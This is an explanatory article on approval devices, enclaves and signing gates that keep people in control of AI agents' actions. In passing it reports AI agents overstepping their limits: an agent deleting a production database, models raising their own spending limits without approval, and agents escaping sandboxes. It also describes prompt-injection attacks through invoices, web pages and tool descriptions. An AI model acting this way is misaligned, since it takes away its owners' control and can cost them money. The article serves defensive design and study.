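# Hardware and software that give people the final say over AI agents' actions

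## What it means for a person to have the final say

An approval gate holds back an AI agent's action until a person approves it, which is one way of keeping a human in the loop. Developers build these gates into coding assistants, payment tools and browser agents because these programs can send money, delete files and write to strangers, and much of that is hard to undo. The person has the final say only if the gate passes a two-part test from *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026): an attacker who takes over the agent still cannot produce the approval, and the approval commits to exactly the action that follows. An "approve" button guarantees neither, since it is often on the same computer as the agent.

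### Agents and the credentials they hold

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that can independently take actions toward complex goals with only limited human oversight. In practice, an agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a browser, a command line or a wallet. According to *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a user first sends a message to a runtime, the program that surrounds the model. The runtime forwards the conversation to the model, which replies with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and the details to give it. The runtime then executes the call. Nothing outside the conversation changes until that last step, so the tool call is "the point at which text becomes action" and the natural place for a gate.

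An agent's tool call can pay a bill only if it comes with a credential the bank accepts, such as a password, a logged-in session or a cryptographic key. Owners hand these over in advance, since an agent that asked for a login at every step would save them little work. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) observe in *I-HITL* that users frequently grant agents broad access to email, payment methods, the command line and browser sessions, and that an agent can use the same access to act against its owner. The bank can't tell from a valid credential whether the owner wanted a particular payment.

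Error, prompt injection and malware can each lead to actions the owner did not want. The coding agent of the software company Replit made such an error in July 2025, when it deleted a production database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the loss to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live data during a development task. In prompt injection, someone places text in an email or web page that the agent reads, and the model follows it as though the owner had written it. Malware doesn't have to influence the model, because a hostile program on the same computer may be able to use the stored credentials directly or alter what the agent sends.

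Designers often plan for all of these at once by assuming the worst case. Breckenridge and colleagues suppose that a hostile agent controls the owner's whole computer, and that every message from the owner to the bank passes through it. They concede that this is a strong assumption, but defend it on the grounds that agents have already escaped the restricted environments meant to contain them, and that language models have found previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers.

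### One payment, from proposal to execution

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to pay a 480 euro invoice from a printing supplier, Alder Print. The agent opens the email, reads the invoice, copies the account number, amount and reference, and issues a tool call to order the transfer. A gate stops the call before it reaches the bank and checks it against rules the owner set earlier, one of which requires approval for any payment above 100 euros. The gate then shows the owner a request to pay 480.00 euros to Alder Print, with the account number and invoice reference. The owner reads the request and approves it. A device turns that decision into a record the bank can check, and the bank makes the transfer once.

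In the stronger designs, the record is a digital signature. The owner's device holds a private key, a very large secret number, and the bank holds a matching public key, which need not be secret. The device computes the signature from the private key and a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the message and the key, but producing it without the private key is infeasible.

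Most schemes sign a hash of the message instead of the message itself. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from data of any length; the widely used SHA-256 function gives 256 bits. Changing a single digit of the data gives a different hash, and no one knows a feasible way to find two messages that share one. Write *m* for the payment order that the owner approved, H for the hash function, *k* for the private key and *K* for the public key. The device computes

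s = Sign(*k*, H(*m*)).

Before executing an order *m′*, the bank computes H(*m′*) afresh and proceeds only if Verify(*K*, H(*m′*), s) succeeds. If *m′* is for 4,800 euros and *m* was for 480, the hashes differ and the check fails.

When the check succeeds, the bank learns only that some device applied the owner's key to this order. Whether a person was involved depends on where the key is stored and what the device requires before it signs. Many designs therefore move the key to an approval device, a separate piece of hardware that shows the request and waits for the owner's decision.

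### Where an approval can fail

According to Kodathala and colleagues, failures can occur in what the person sees, what the device signs or what the system executes. The Alder Print payment can go wrong at any one of these points while the other two work as intended.

- **What is shown.** The owner's screen reads "480 euros to Alder Print", but the order behind it names another account. This can happen whenever the agent writes the description that the owner reads, or when malware controls the screen. The owner has then approved a description, and the signature may be perfectly valid for an order that the owner never saw.
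- **What is signed.** The screen is truthful, but the approval covers less than the order. A one-time code typed into a form, for instance, need not have any connection with an amount or a payee. It records that the owner agreed to something, and it could serve for a different payment just as well. Engineers call the missing property effect binding: an approval should be valid only for the exact action that the person approved.
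- **What is executed.** The owner saw the right order and the device signed it, but the software that carries it out does not compare the two. It sends a changed order, or sends the right one twice.

A screen that reliably shows the truth requires a trusted path, a channel between a person and trusted code that other software can neither imitate nor alter. An old example is Ctrl+Alt+Del on Windows. Ordinary programs cannot intercept this key combination, so a user who presses it before typing a password knows that the login screen belongs to the operating system and is not a look-alike. An agent's chat window is not a trusted path, because the agent can write the question there and perhaps the answer too.

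In security engineering, a component is "trusted" if the guarantee fails when that component misbehaves, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it. Engineers call the full set of these components the trusted computing base, and they try to keep it small. If the owner approves the invoice in a browser on the agent's own computer, the set includes the operating system, the browser, its extensions and every program with enough privileges to interfere with them. If the owner approves on a phone, the set no longer includes the computer, but it does include the phone, the service that prepares the request and the bank. Kodathala and colleagues draw a similar boundary. They trust a separate gateway machine, the owner's device and the chip or software that holds the key, but nothing that the agent can reach.

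### Four separate questions

Discussions of agent security tend to run together several things that a system might check about the Alder Print payment.

Identification means establishing that a request comes from the owner's agent, working for the owner, and not from a stranger using the owner's name in a chat channel. Authorization means checking whether the owner's rules allow the request. The rules may permit payments to known suppliers and forbid transfers abroad, for example, and a program can test a tool call against them with nobody present. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* handles both by tying each message to an identity and checking each call against that user's permissions. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, also lists identification and authorization as separate topics in its consultation on agents, alongside auditing, non-repudiation (evidence that a person cannot later disown)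 and controls against prompt injection.

An agent can have a sound identity and stay within its permissions while paying an invoice that the owner would have refused, so those checks don't establish that a person approved the action. Kodathala and colleagues present their later system as a way to establish this, which the earlier gateway had left open. A signature doesn't show whether the person understood the action. The owner may have pressed the button without reading, or may have read the account number without knowing whether it was Alder Print's. Breckenridge and colleagues explicitly exclude this problem from their model, including how to word a request and whether people merely rubber-stamp it, and Kodathala and colleagues report no data from human subjects. A proof or test of whether approval took place can therefore be sound without showing how good the approver's judgement was.

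### Why care on the user's part is not enough

An owner who reads each request carefully can still lose the final say, because the owner can judge only the request on the screen. If the account number there is false, reading it twice does not help, and if the agent can supply the approval itself, the owner has nothing to read. This can happen without an attacker. In tests that Breckenridge and colleagues ran on a commercial wallet service, most models raised their own spending limit at least once without the owner's approval. Kodathala and colleagues conclude more generally that an approval's independence depends on where it comes from. A passkey, a signing key that the user unlocks on a device, is a separate safeguard if it is on the owner's phone but not if it is on the agent's own computer, however carefully the owner guards it.

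Other people, such as a bank or an employer, may also need to know that a human being decided, whatever the owner would prefer. Breckenridge and colleagues define a strong version of their requirement to cover owners who try to hand their approvals over to the agent, out of laziness or to blame it later.

A second model could review the payment instead of a person, but Wang and colleagues argue that people are indispensable at present. They examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that all of them kept people involved in some way and that 15 paused for approval while the agent was running. They read this convergence as a natural experiment that favours human participation, which seems too strong. Vendors may have chosen approval prompts because they are easy to build or because they move responsibility onto the user, and a count of adopters does not measure how many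 bad actions the prompts stop. Wang and colleagues argue more convincingly that some of the information needed for the decision is missing from the text that any model sees. The owner may be in dispute with Alder Print, or may have paid the bill in cash last week, and even a more capable model would lack that information unless someone supplied it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law also requires some AI systems to be designed for human oversight. The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and its Article 14 covers oversight of those it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's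 risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds them in or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

Article 14 also lists what the people in charge must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

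These duties make intervention possible but do not generally require a system to wait for approval before it acts. The closest rule to an approval requirement covers remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 does not mention keys, signatures or separate devices, or specify how a provider should prevent a system from supplying the human decision itself.

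None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a set of amendments published in July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. A system whose type was lawfully on the market before the relevant date may stay there without new obligations until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

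The Act has no separate category for agents because, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, legislators wrote it before agents came into wide use. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the general rules for AI systems cover agents, and that the high-risk duties apply only to agents that qualify as high-risk. The agent that pays Alder Print probably does not qualify, because paying suppliers is not among the uses listed in *Annex III*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The closest entry concerns judging people's creditworthiness. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, the Commission's draft guidelines say that a system whose intended purpose matches no listed use cannot count as high-risk under Annex III. Article 14 will therefore not apply to most office and household agents, and the people who build and buy them will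 choose whether a person has the final say.

### The cost of asking

The main objection to approval gates is that they can remove the benefit of using an agent. The NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, describes agents as valuable to businesses because they make autonomous decisions at scale with limited human supervision. An owner who has to open each invoice and compare it with each request saves little besides typing. The burden is heavier in programming. Wang and colleagues describe how one request to reorganise a login module can trigger dozens of prompts, one for every file change, shell command and outside call, each of which interrupts the developer's other work. The interruptions can also weaken the safeguard by causing approval fatigue, in which a person pays less attention as they answer more requests.

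One response is to ask less often. National cyber agencies recommend this in joint guidance, keeping human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Another is to let a model or classifier judge the proposed action in the person's place, as some deployed agents already do. Many products also offer an "always allow" button, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, silently widens what the agent may do.

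Each of these moves part of the decision from the moment of action to the earlier point when someone sets a threshold or chooses a reviewer. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that approval in their own system cannot stop an effect that the rules already permit. If the owner tires of being asked and raises the limit from 100 to 500 euros, the Alder Print invoice and a forged one for the same amount will both go through without approval.

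## Devices that show the request and wait for a person

When a gate requires the owner's approval for the Alder Print payment, the request must appear on a screen the agent cannot alter, and the owner must answer through a button or sensor the agent cannot operate. An approval device provides both, and a signing key that stays inside it.

### The trusted path before agents

Security engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. The US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for secure computer systems, nicknamed the Orange Book, required the more secure classes of system to have a trusted path for logging in, which only the user could open. Operating systems provided this path through a secure attention key, a key or key combination that the kernel (the core of the operating system) handles itself. Microsoft chose Ctrl+Alt+Del as the secure attention key for Windows NT in 1993.

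A secure attention key is poorly suited to approving an agent's actions. Its guarantee depends on the operating system, which Breckenridge and colleagues assume a hostile agent controls. It also relies on the owner to start the exchange, but approval requests come from the agent's side, often while the owner is doing something else. A separate device avoids both problems. Its own software draws everything on its screen, so the owner knows where a prompt came from even without having started the exchange.

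### How a hardware wallet signs a payment

The best-known approval devices are hardware wallets, which people buy to protect cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency payment takes effect once the network accepts a signed transaction, and no bank can reverse it, so whoever can sign with the owner's key controls the money. *SoK* (Homoliak and Perešíni, 2024), a survey of wallet designs, describes devices that keep the key in sealed storage, show the transaction to the user and release only signatures. Many wallets store the key in a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip like those in bank cards.

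Suppose that Alder Print accepts a digital currency. The payment then goes through these steps:

1. Wallet software on the computer, which the agent may control, builds a transaction with the supplier's address and the amount. It has no signature yet, so the network would reject it.
2. The computer sends the unsigned transaction to the device over USB or Bluetooth.
3. Software on the device interprets the data and shows it on the device's own screen. According to Ledger's *Signing transactions and messages*, a guide for developers from the wallet maker Ledger, the first screen names the kind of operation, such as a Bitcoin transfer. The owner can reject it there without reading further.
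4. The owner compares the address and amount with the invoice and presses a button to approve.
5. The secure element signs the transaction, and the device returns the signature to the computer.
6. The computer sends the signed transaction to the network, which checks the signature. If the agent has changed the amount since the approval, the check fails.

The agent can build and send the transaction, but it cannot press the button or copy the key. The agent can also withhold a transaction, so the device prevents unwanted payments but does not guarantee that wanted ones go through.

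Devices differ in which chip controls the screen. On the Ledger Flex and Stax, the secure element controls the touchscreen directly. On the Ledger Nano X, a separate microcontroller runs the screen and buttons, and the secure element checks that chip's firmware at every startup. Breckenridge and colleagues accept both designs as trusted displays, meaning screens on which an attacker cannot show a false request, although the Nano X has one more component that must work correctly.

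Even a trusted display helps only if the device can interpret the request. When the device lacks the information to do so, Ledger's guide allows a generic prompt as a fallback but advises developers to avoid it. An owner who approves such a prompt is signing something they have not read. This weakness contributed to the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, and readable transaction formats are meant to remove it. Homoliak and Perešíni add that hardware wallets do not protect against an attacker with full access to the device.

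### A touch without a screen

Some devices, such as the early Ledger Nano, have a button and a protected key but no display. Homoliak and Perešíni class this model as vulnerable to a compromised computer because its owner could not check the details of a transaction before signing.

Security keys such as the YubiKey, which people use mainly to log in to websites, have the same gap. When the owner registers one with a service, the device creates a key pair in secure hardware, keeps the private key and returns the public key with a certificate from the manufacturer. Later, the service sends a challenge, and the device signs it after the owner touches the device. Software on the computer cannot produce the touch, so an agent cannot get a signature while the owner is asleep.

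The owner, however, has to rely on the computer to show what the touch will approve, so a touch meant for the Alder Print invoice could sign a different payment. Breckenridge and colleagues describe such a confirmation as a single bit, because it shows the service that the person agreed but not which message they agreed to.

Wultra's Talisman, a USB token that banks and companies issue to their customers, has its own screen. The service encodes the action in the challenge, and the token displays the action to the owner, who approves it by typing a PIN on the token's keypad. The signature covers the displayed fields and a nonce, a number the service uses only once, so the bank can refuse a second payment that reuses the approval.

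### Ledger's tools for agents

Ledger, a Paris company founded in 2014, now markets its wallets as approval devices for AI agents. In its April roadmap, *Securing Your Agents With A Hardware Root of Trust* (2026), it promised a series of tools over the rest of the year. It opened a preview of the first ones in June. It launched them as the Ledger Agent Stack on 16 July, according to The Block's *Ledger unveils hardware-backed Agent Stack to prevent rogue AI transactions* (2026).

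In its June announcement, Ledger (2026) described four open-source components. One is a set of written instructions, or "skills", that a coding agent can follow to add Ledger approvals to an application. Another is the Wallet CLI, a command-line program that an agent can use to look up balances and prepare payments or currency swaps. The other two are command-line programs for companies, including one for accounts that require signatures from several people. An agent can read balances and past transactions without confirmation, but anything that moves money must be confirmed on the device. The payments company MoonPay had already connected its agent wallet to Ledger devices, and FF News reported that every swap and transfer goes to the device for approval.

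A later tool, Agent Intent, is for agents that run remotely while the owner is away. The owner registers an agent with the device, the agent adds proposed actions to a queue, and the owner approves or rejects each one later. In one of Ledger's examples, an agent finds a flight to Lisbon for under $300 and drafts the card payment, and the owner confirms the exact charge on the device. The queue spares the owner constant interruptions, but some proposals lose their value while they wait. In another of Ledger's examples, an agent drafts a swap as soon as the price of the cryptocurrency ether falls by 10% in a day, but the swap has to wait until the owner picks up the device.

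The roadmap's promises and the tools in Ledger's developer documentation on 24 November 2026 compare as follows.

| Tool | Purpose | Planned for | Status in the documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and Wallet CLI | Prepare actions for approval on the device | April to June | Available |
| Agent Identity | Tie an agent's identity to Ledger hardware | April to June | Not listed |
| Agent Intent | Queue an agent's proposals for later approval | July to September | Available |
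| Agent Policies | Let an agent act alone within set limits | July to September | Not listed |
| Proof of Human | Show that a real, unique person is behind an agent | October to December | Not listed |

Ledger says even the available tools are in early development. Its documentation from 25 August covered only the Wallet CLI and the skills, so Agent Intent appeared late in the planned quarter or after it. Unlike the other tools, Agent Policies would let an owner set a limit, such as $500 of spending a day, and the agent would need approval only for actions outside it.

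Ledger has a commercial interest in persuading people that software alone cannot protect them, because its tools require a device it sells. The Block reported that the company was said to be exploring a stock market listing that could value it at more than $4 billion. Ledger's central claim is that a compromised agent cannot move funds without a physical confirmation. The claim follows from how hardware wallets work, but it describes the design rather than a test result. Ledger says that more than 1,000 agents took part in its private preview, which is evidence of interest in the tools but not of their security. Under its legal notice, Ledger supplies the tools "as is" and disclaims liability for unauthorised access.

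Keeping the key on a separate device does not keep the owner's transactions private. *Ledger’s SDK snitched users’ transaction data and device info* (Wise, 2026) reported that the default software for connecting wallet apps to Ledger devices had been sending signing details to the company's servers. These details could reveal what the owner signs, but they do not let Ledger approve a payment.

### Buttons and sensors on phones

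Most people already carry a phone that could serve as an approval device, with a screen, a fingerprint or face sensor, and hardware that protects keys. But a phone is less isolated than a hardware wallet because it runs many other programs, possibly including an agent. Software on the phone can generate taps, so a tap on an "approve" button is weak evidence that a person was involved.

Phone makers therefore connect some inputs, such as the fingerprint or face sensor, directly to secure hardware, bypassing the operating system. The hardware can then require a reading that matches the owner before it signs with a key, so an agent that controls the touchscreen cannot approve a request.

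Apple applies the same idea to a button and calls it "secure intent". Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link from the button to the Secure Enclave, the part of an Apple device that protects its keys. On an iPhone with Face ID, the owner double-presses the side button to confirm an Apple Pay purchase. Apple designed the link so that even software that controls the kernel cannot imitate the press. Every iPhone since the iPhone X and every Mac with Apple's own processors has this link. Daring Fireball's *‘Secure Intent’ on Apple Devices* (2021) explains that Apple uses a physical button because an on-screen confirmation would be only as secure as the operating system that displays it.

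Secure intent protects the person's response, but the operating system still displays the request. If malware controls the screen, a genuine double-press can approve a payment the owner never saw, much as a touch on a security key can.

### Android Protected Confirmation

Google tried to protect the request itself as well. Android Protected Confirmation, which became available with Android 9 in 2018, displayed the request from inside an enclave, a part of the processor that runs code shielded from the rest of the phone. The security writer Michael Cobb gave transferring large sums of money and controlling medical devices as intended uses.

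Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* explains the mechanism. An app, such as a bank's, creates a signing key that works only with proof that the owner confirmed the request. To request a payment, the app passes the text to a small program in the enclave, which shows it on the screen. If the owner agrees, the program issues a confirmation token, a cryptographic statement that the owner accepted that text. Android's key-management component, also in the enclave, checks the token before it signs. The bank can then verify that the owner confirmed the text on the protected screen, even if an attacker controlled the rest of Android.

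The Android Open Source Project's *Protected confirmation implementation* lists the strict conditions phone makers had to meet. No component under the kernel's control could drive the wire to the confirmation button. The prompt had to ignore all input for at least one second, to give the owner time to react to an unexpected request. It also had to cancel the transaction if the full message did not fit on the screen, so that nobody could approve a message with its ending cut off.

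These conditions made the feature hard to support, and few apps used it. *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, an Android code change archived by OmniROM, an independent version of Android, gives the reasons for dropping it. Each manufacturer had to maintain its own display code inside the enclave because no shared version was possible. App developers preferred keys that require a fingerprint or other unlocking step, which the note describes as "less secure than Trusted UI" but more widespread.

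Exactly how Android withdrew the feature is less clear. A later change, preserved in OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, undid the first one as an "inadvertent partial deprecation". By October 2026, however, Breckenridge and colleagues were citing Android's own documentation as showing that the feature was deprecated, and they give the same two reasons, high cost and low adoption. Neither is a security flaw, so the design could return if agents create more demand for it.

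### Countersign, an approval device made from a phone app

In October 2026, Breckenridge and colleagues presented Countersign, a prototype that turns an ordinary Android phone or iPhone into an approval device. Because a phone's software controls its screen, Countersign gives the service that carries out the action, such as a bank, evidence that the right app is running on an uncompromised phone.

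The owner first enrols the phone. The app creates a signing key in the phone's secure hardware and sends the matching public key to the service with an attestation, which is hardware-signed evidence of which code the hardware runs or where a key was made. On Android, a certificate that leads back to Google confirms that the private key is in secure hardware, that the Countersign app created it and that the owner must authenticate before each use. Google's Play Integrity separately reports whether the phone's system is unmodified and whether the app matches the version on Google Play. The service ties this evidence to a fresh challenge, so an attacker cannot present an old enrolment as a new one.

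Attestation establishes that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app, but the service has to confirm separately that the phone belongs to the right person. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest enrolling the phone from a session that the owner logged in to before the agent gained control of the computer.

After enrolment, the app can show the Alder Print request on the phone. On Android, it prevents other apps from drawing over the request and checks at approval that nothing covers its window. iPhones do not let one app draw over another. Other software may still be able to read the request, but it cannot change what the owner sees unless the operating system is compromised. The owner approves with a fingerprint or face scan, and the key signs the exact text on the screen. The secure hardware confirms only that the scan succeeded, so the link between the scan and the text depends on the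 app and the operating system. Protected Confirmation had removed that dependence.

The guarantees are weaker on an iPhone in three respects:

- **The operating system.** Apple's App Attest service can confirm that a genuine copy of the app is running on a genuine Apple device, but not that the operating system is intact. The service has to assume that nobody has removed Apple's restrictions from the phone.
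- **The biometric check.** An App Attest key cannot require a face or fingerprint scan. Countersign therefore creates a second key that does, and uses the App Attest key to vouch for it. The service has to take the app's word for the scan requirement, whereas on Android the hardware's certificate confirms it.
- **The age of the evidence.** On Android, Countersign requests a new integrity report with every approval, though this cannot reveal an attack on the kernel since the phone last started. On an iPhone, the evidence dates from enrolment, which may have been months earlier.

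The core logic takes about 800 lines of code for the service and about 150 for each phone app, excluding the user interface and other routine parts. This is short enough for a reviewer to read in full, and it suggests that other developers could build something similar. However, the owner also has to trust the phone's entire operating system and the attestation services of Google or Apple. If those services are unavailable, new owners cannot enrol.

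### Cost, lost keys and adoption

Countersign's main practical advantage is that people don't have to buy or carry a new device. Dedicated devices usually serve a narrow purpose, such as cryptocurrency or one bank's accounts. Ledger plans a device with broader uses, the Atom, a wallet that also runs a full Android system with everyday apps such as WhatsApp. Faridi (2026), in *Ledger Atom*, reports that it is due in mid-2027. Brooks (2026), in *Ledger’s Atom puts a smartphone around crypto custody*, gives the price as $849 and adds that questions remain about recovery, updates and how owners will verify transactions. The Atom would isolate approvals in separate hardware, but at that price few people are likely to buy one just to approve invoices.

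Every approval device also needs a plan for loss or breakage, but recovery can weaken the guarantee that the owner approved a request on the device. Most Ledger apps use keys that the device derives from a recovery phrase, a list of words that the owner writes down and can enter into a replacement. The owner could also enter those words into software that the agent controls, so a bank that receives a signature from such a key cannot be sure that the owner approved the payment on the device. This matters most when the bank or an employer needs proof that the owner did not let the agent decide. Breckenridge and colleagues find that Ledger's hardware could provide this proof with a key that the owner cannot extract, but doing so would require a purpose-built app because Ledger's existing apps do not offer it.

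Countersign uses a key that the owner cannot extract, and the prototype has no recovery procedure. An owner who lost the phone would have to enrol a new one or restore an encrypted copy of the key from a trusted party, such as the service. Either would need as much protection as the original enrolment, because an agent that could complete it would have its own approval key.

The larger obstacle to adoption may be the services that receive the approvals. A bank has to change its systems to request a signature, check it and refuse to act without one. If it still accepts a code sent by email, an agent with access to the inbox can approve payments, however good the owner's device is. Actions on the owner's own computer are harder to secure, since no outside service can block the agent from deleting files, for example. Breckenridge and colleagues note that their approach would require a local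 service, isolated from the agent, to control access to those files.

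## Enclaves and policy engines that hold an agent's keys

In some designs, the owner sets rules in advance rather than approving every action. Hardware that holds the signing key signs actions the rules allow, and anything else needs the owner's approval. With a limit of 100 euros, for example, the agent can pay a 60 euro bill for paper without the owner seeing it, but the owner still has to approve the Alder Print invoice, which is over the limit.

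A policy engine is a program that compares a request with the rules. It protects the owner only if the agent can neither copy the key nor change the rules. Companies therefore keep the key in an enclave on a server or in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs without releasing its keys.

### How an enclave shows which code it runs

A wallet company may run its policy engine on a cloud provider's servers. On an ordinary server, the provider's hypervisor, the software that divides the machine among customers, can read everything in a customer's memory, including keys. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD's server processors remove that access. The processor runs a customer's whole virtual machine as an enclave, encrypts its memory with a key the hypervisor never has, and detects attempts to alter it. Intel's equivalent is TDX, and Nvidia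 offers similar protection for the graphics processors that run AI models.

Encryption does not tell the owner which program is inside the enclave. The owner therefore needs remote attestation before handing over a payment key. On AMD's processors it works as follows:

1. **Measurement.** As the server loads the virtual machine, a separate security processor on the chip hashes each page of memory in turn. Write *p*ᵢ for the contents of page *i*, *a*ᵢ for its address, type and permissions, and *d*ᵢ for the running result. Then *d*ᵢ = H(*d*ᵢ₋₁, H(*p*ᵢ), *a*ᵢ), where H is the hash function SHA-384. Each result depends on the one before, so changing a single byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, changes the final value.
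2. **Signed report.** The running machine requests a report of about one kilobyte. It contains the measurement, the firmware versions and 64 bytes that the machine chooses, typically a hash that covers a new public key and a random number from the verifier. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into the chip during manufacture.
3. **Verification.** The owner, or a program acting for the owner, checks that the signature leads back to AMD's root key through valid certificates, that the firmware is recent enough and that the measurement matches the expected value. To know that value, someone must be able to rebuild the software and get an identical copy, byte for byte.
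4. **Release of the key.** If every check succeeds, the owner sends the payment key over an encrypted connection. The public key in the report shows that the connection ends inside the enclave.

Nvidia's graphics processors also release their session keys only after attestation has passed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

### What attestation does not prove

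A valid report proves that genuine hardware with a particular firmware version started particular code. Asad and colleagues explain that the report does not prove that the code is correct, or that nobody has compromised it since it started. The operator can also switch the enclave off at any time.

The measurement excludes anything the machine loads after startup. A policy engine that reads its rules from a file after startup therefore has the same measurement whether the spending cap is 100 euros or 100,000. To show which rules apply, the engine could include a hash of them in the 64 bytes it adds to the report. *Introducing Verifiable Policy Decisions* describes a related service from Turnkey, a company that provides wallets to developers. Customers can obtain proof that an enclave processed each policy decision, but this does not make a badly written rule safer.

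*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes running the agent itself in an enclave to guarantee the integrity of its reasoning. Attestation can show that the owner's chosen software is running, but it cannot give that guarantee, because the same software could read a forged invoice and pay it.

### A hardware keystore for agents

Agents increasingly sign software changes and documents, often with keys in files that they can read. A hardware keystore, such as a security module or the TPM chip found in many computers, prevents them from reading the key. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) point out that a keystore alone leaves a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program can use its legitimate authority on behalf of the wrong person. The agent can still ask the keystore to sign the wrong document.

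The design places a checking program between the agent and the keystore. The operator first registers the agent with a capability scope, a list of the tools it may use and the kinds of input it may give them. Each conversation begins with an exchange of one-time keys, which produces an encrypted session token. The token records the scope, a quota of signatures, an expiry time and the user's exact request. In the tests, a session lasted 300 seconds and allowed 15 signatures.

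When the agent requests a signature, the program checks the quota and scope, and compares the content with any hash the operator committed to beforehand. If the agent has fetched a web page during the session, the program also sends the request to a person, since the page could contain a prompt injection. An automated reviewer separately checks whether the request fits what the user asked for.

How much a person has to do during the run depends on whether the exact change is known before the agent starts. Sambrook and Sovio illustrate this with a software repair:

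- **The change is known.** The operator has reviewed a finished patch and asks the agent only to apply it. Before the agent reads anything, the operator registers the patch's hash through a command that the agent cannot use. The program refuses to sign any other content, and the comparison takes less than a millisecond. Nobody has to approve the signature during the run.
- **The change is not known.** The operator asks the agent to find and fix a bug. The fix does not exist yet, so there is no hash to register. The signing request waits for a person, and it fails if nobody answers in time.

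The same distinction applies to payments. An owner who agreed a price of 480 euros when ordering from Alder Print can commit to the amount and the account before the agent opens the invoice. If the price first appears in the invoice, the owner has to check it then.

### Results of the keystore tests

Sambrook and Sovio tested the design on three language models, running each model four times on 12 combinations of task and prompt injection. Without the checks, 26 of the 144 attacks succeeded (18.1%). With them, none did, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends to 2.6%. Some attacks tried to read a private key, and the others tried to obtain a wrong signature. Without the checks, the wrong-signature attacks succeeded in 18 of 108 trials, so denying the agent access to the key was not enough to prevent them.

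The zero mainly confirms that the program works as designed, not that the models resist injection. Once the operator has committed to a hash, a substituted document fails the comparison even if the injection has completely misled the agent. The 18.1% is not an estimate of everyday risk, because the test instructions required the models to follow every instruction they met, and the combined figure leaves out a fourth model that resisted 47 of 48 attacks.

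Sambrook and Sovio also tested requests with no committed hash, using compromised tool descriptions to mislead two of the models. The attacks succeeded in 87% and 100% of trials without the approval requirement, and in none with it. No person took part and the requests expired unanswered, so the test shows that the gate held them, but not whether an approver would have refused them. In a separate test of harmless work, the software automatically gave any approval needed, and all 20 tasks that the models attempted went through.

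The automated reviewer was much less dependable. On its own, it stopped all 60 simple substitutions but none of the 60 that the researchers had adapted to mislead it. The researchers therefore use it only to reduce the number of requests that reach a person.

The design is too slow for busy services, but fast enough for a firm that signs a few contracts a day. A signature took about 0.35 seconds on a physical TPM, or 1.4 seconds with the automated reviewer. When 20 agents shared one TPM, 67 of 100 signing calls failed, almost all because the session expired during the wait.

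The design also relies on the operating system beneath the checking program being sound. Breckenridge and colleagues assume an agent that controls the whole computer. Such an agent could interfere with the checks while the keystore kept signing. One remedy is to put the rules in the same protected hardware as the key.

### Signing modules with several approvers

Ledger's *Don’t Give the Agent the Keys* (2026) describes a service for companies in which a person uses a Ledger device to set a policy in a hardware security module. The policy can require one signature, or signatures from two of three approvers or three of five, perhaps including the chief financial officer. It can also depend on the amount, the recipient or the time of day. The module signs requests that satisfy the policy. Any other action stops until a person approves it on a device.

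Requiring several approvers reduces the effect of one person's mistake. Suppose that each approver has a probability *p* of accepting a forged request and that they decide independently. The probability that at least three of five accept it is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

With *p* = 0.1, this is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single approver. The difference shrinks when the approvers do not decide independently, for example because they all read the same misleading description or each assumes a colleague has checked it. The rule also lets work continue when two people are away.

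The keystore has no such protection against a careless operator, since one person can register the hash of a bad document. Its advantage is that the operator registers the hash before the agent has read anything that could influence the request, whereas approvers in a company often see a payment only after the agent has prepared it. A firm could combine the two by having three of five people approve a hash in advance, but that would take a lot of staff time for a 480 euro invoice.

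### Agent wallets and spending caps

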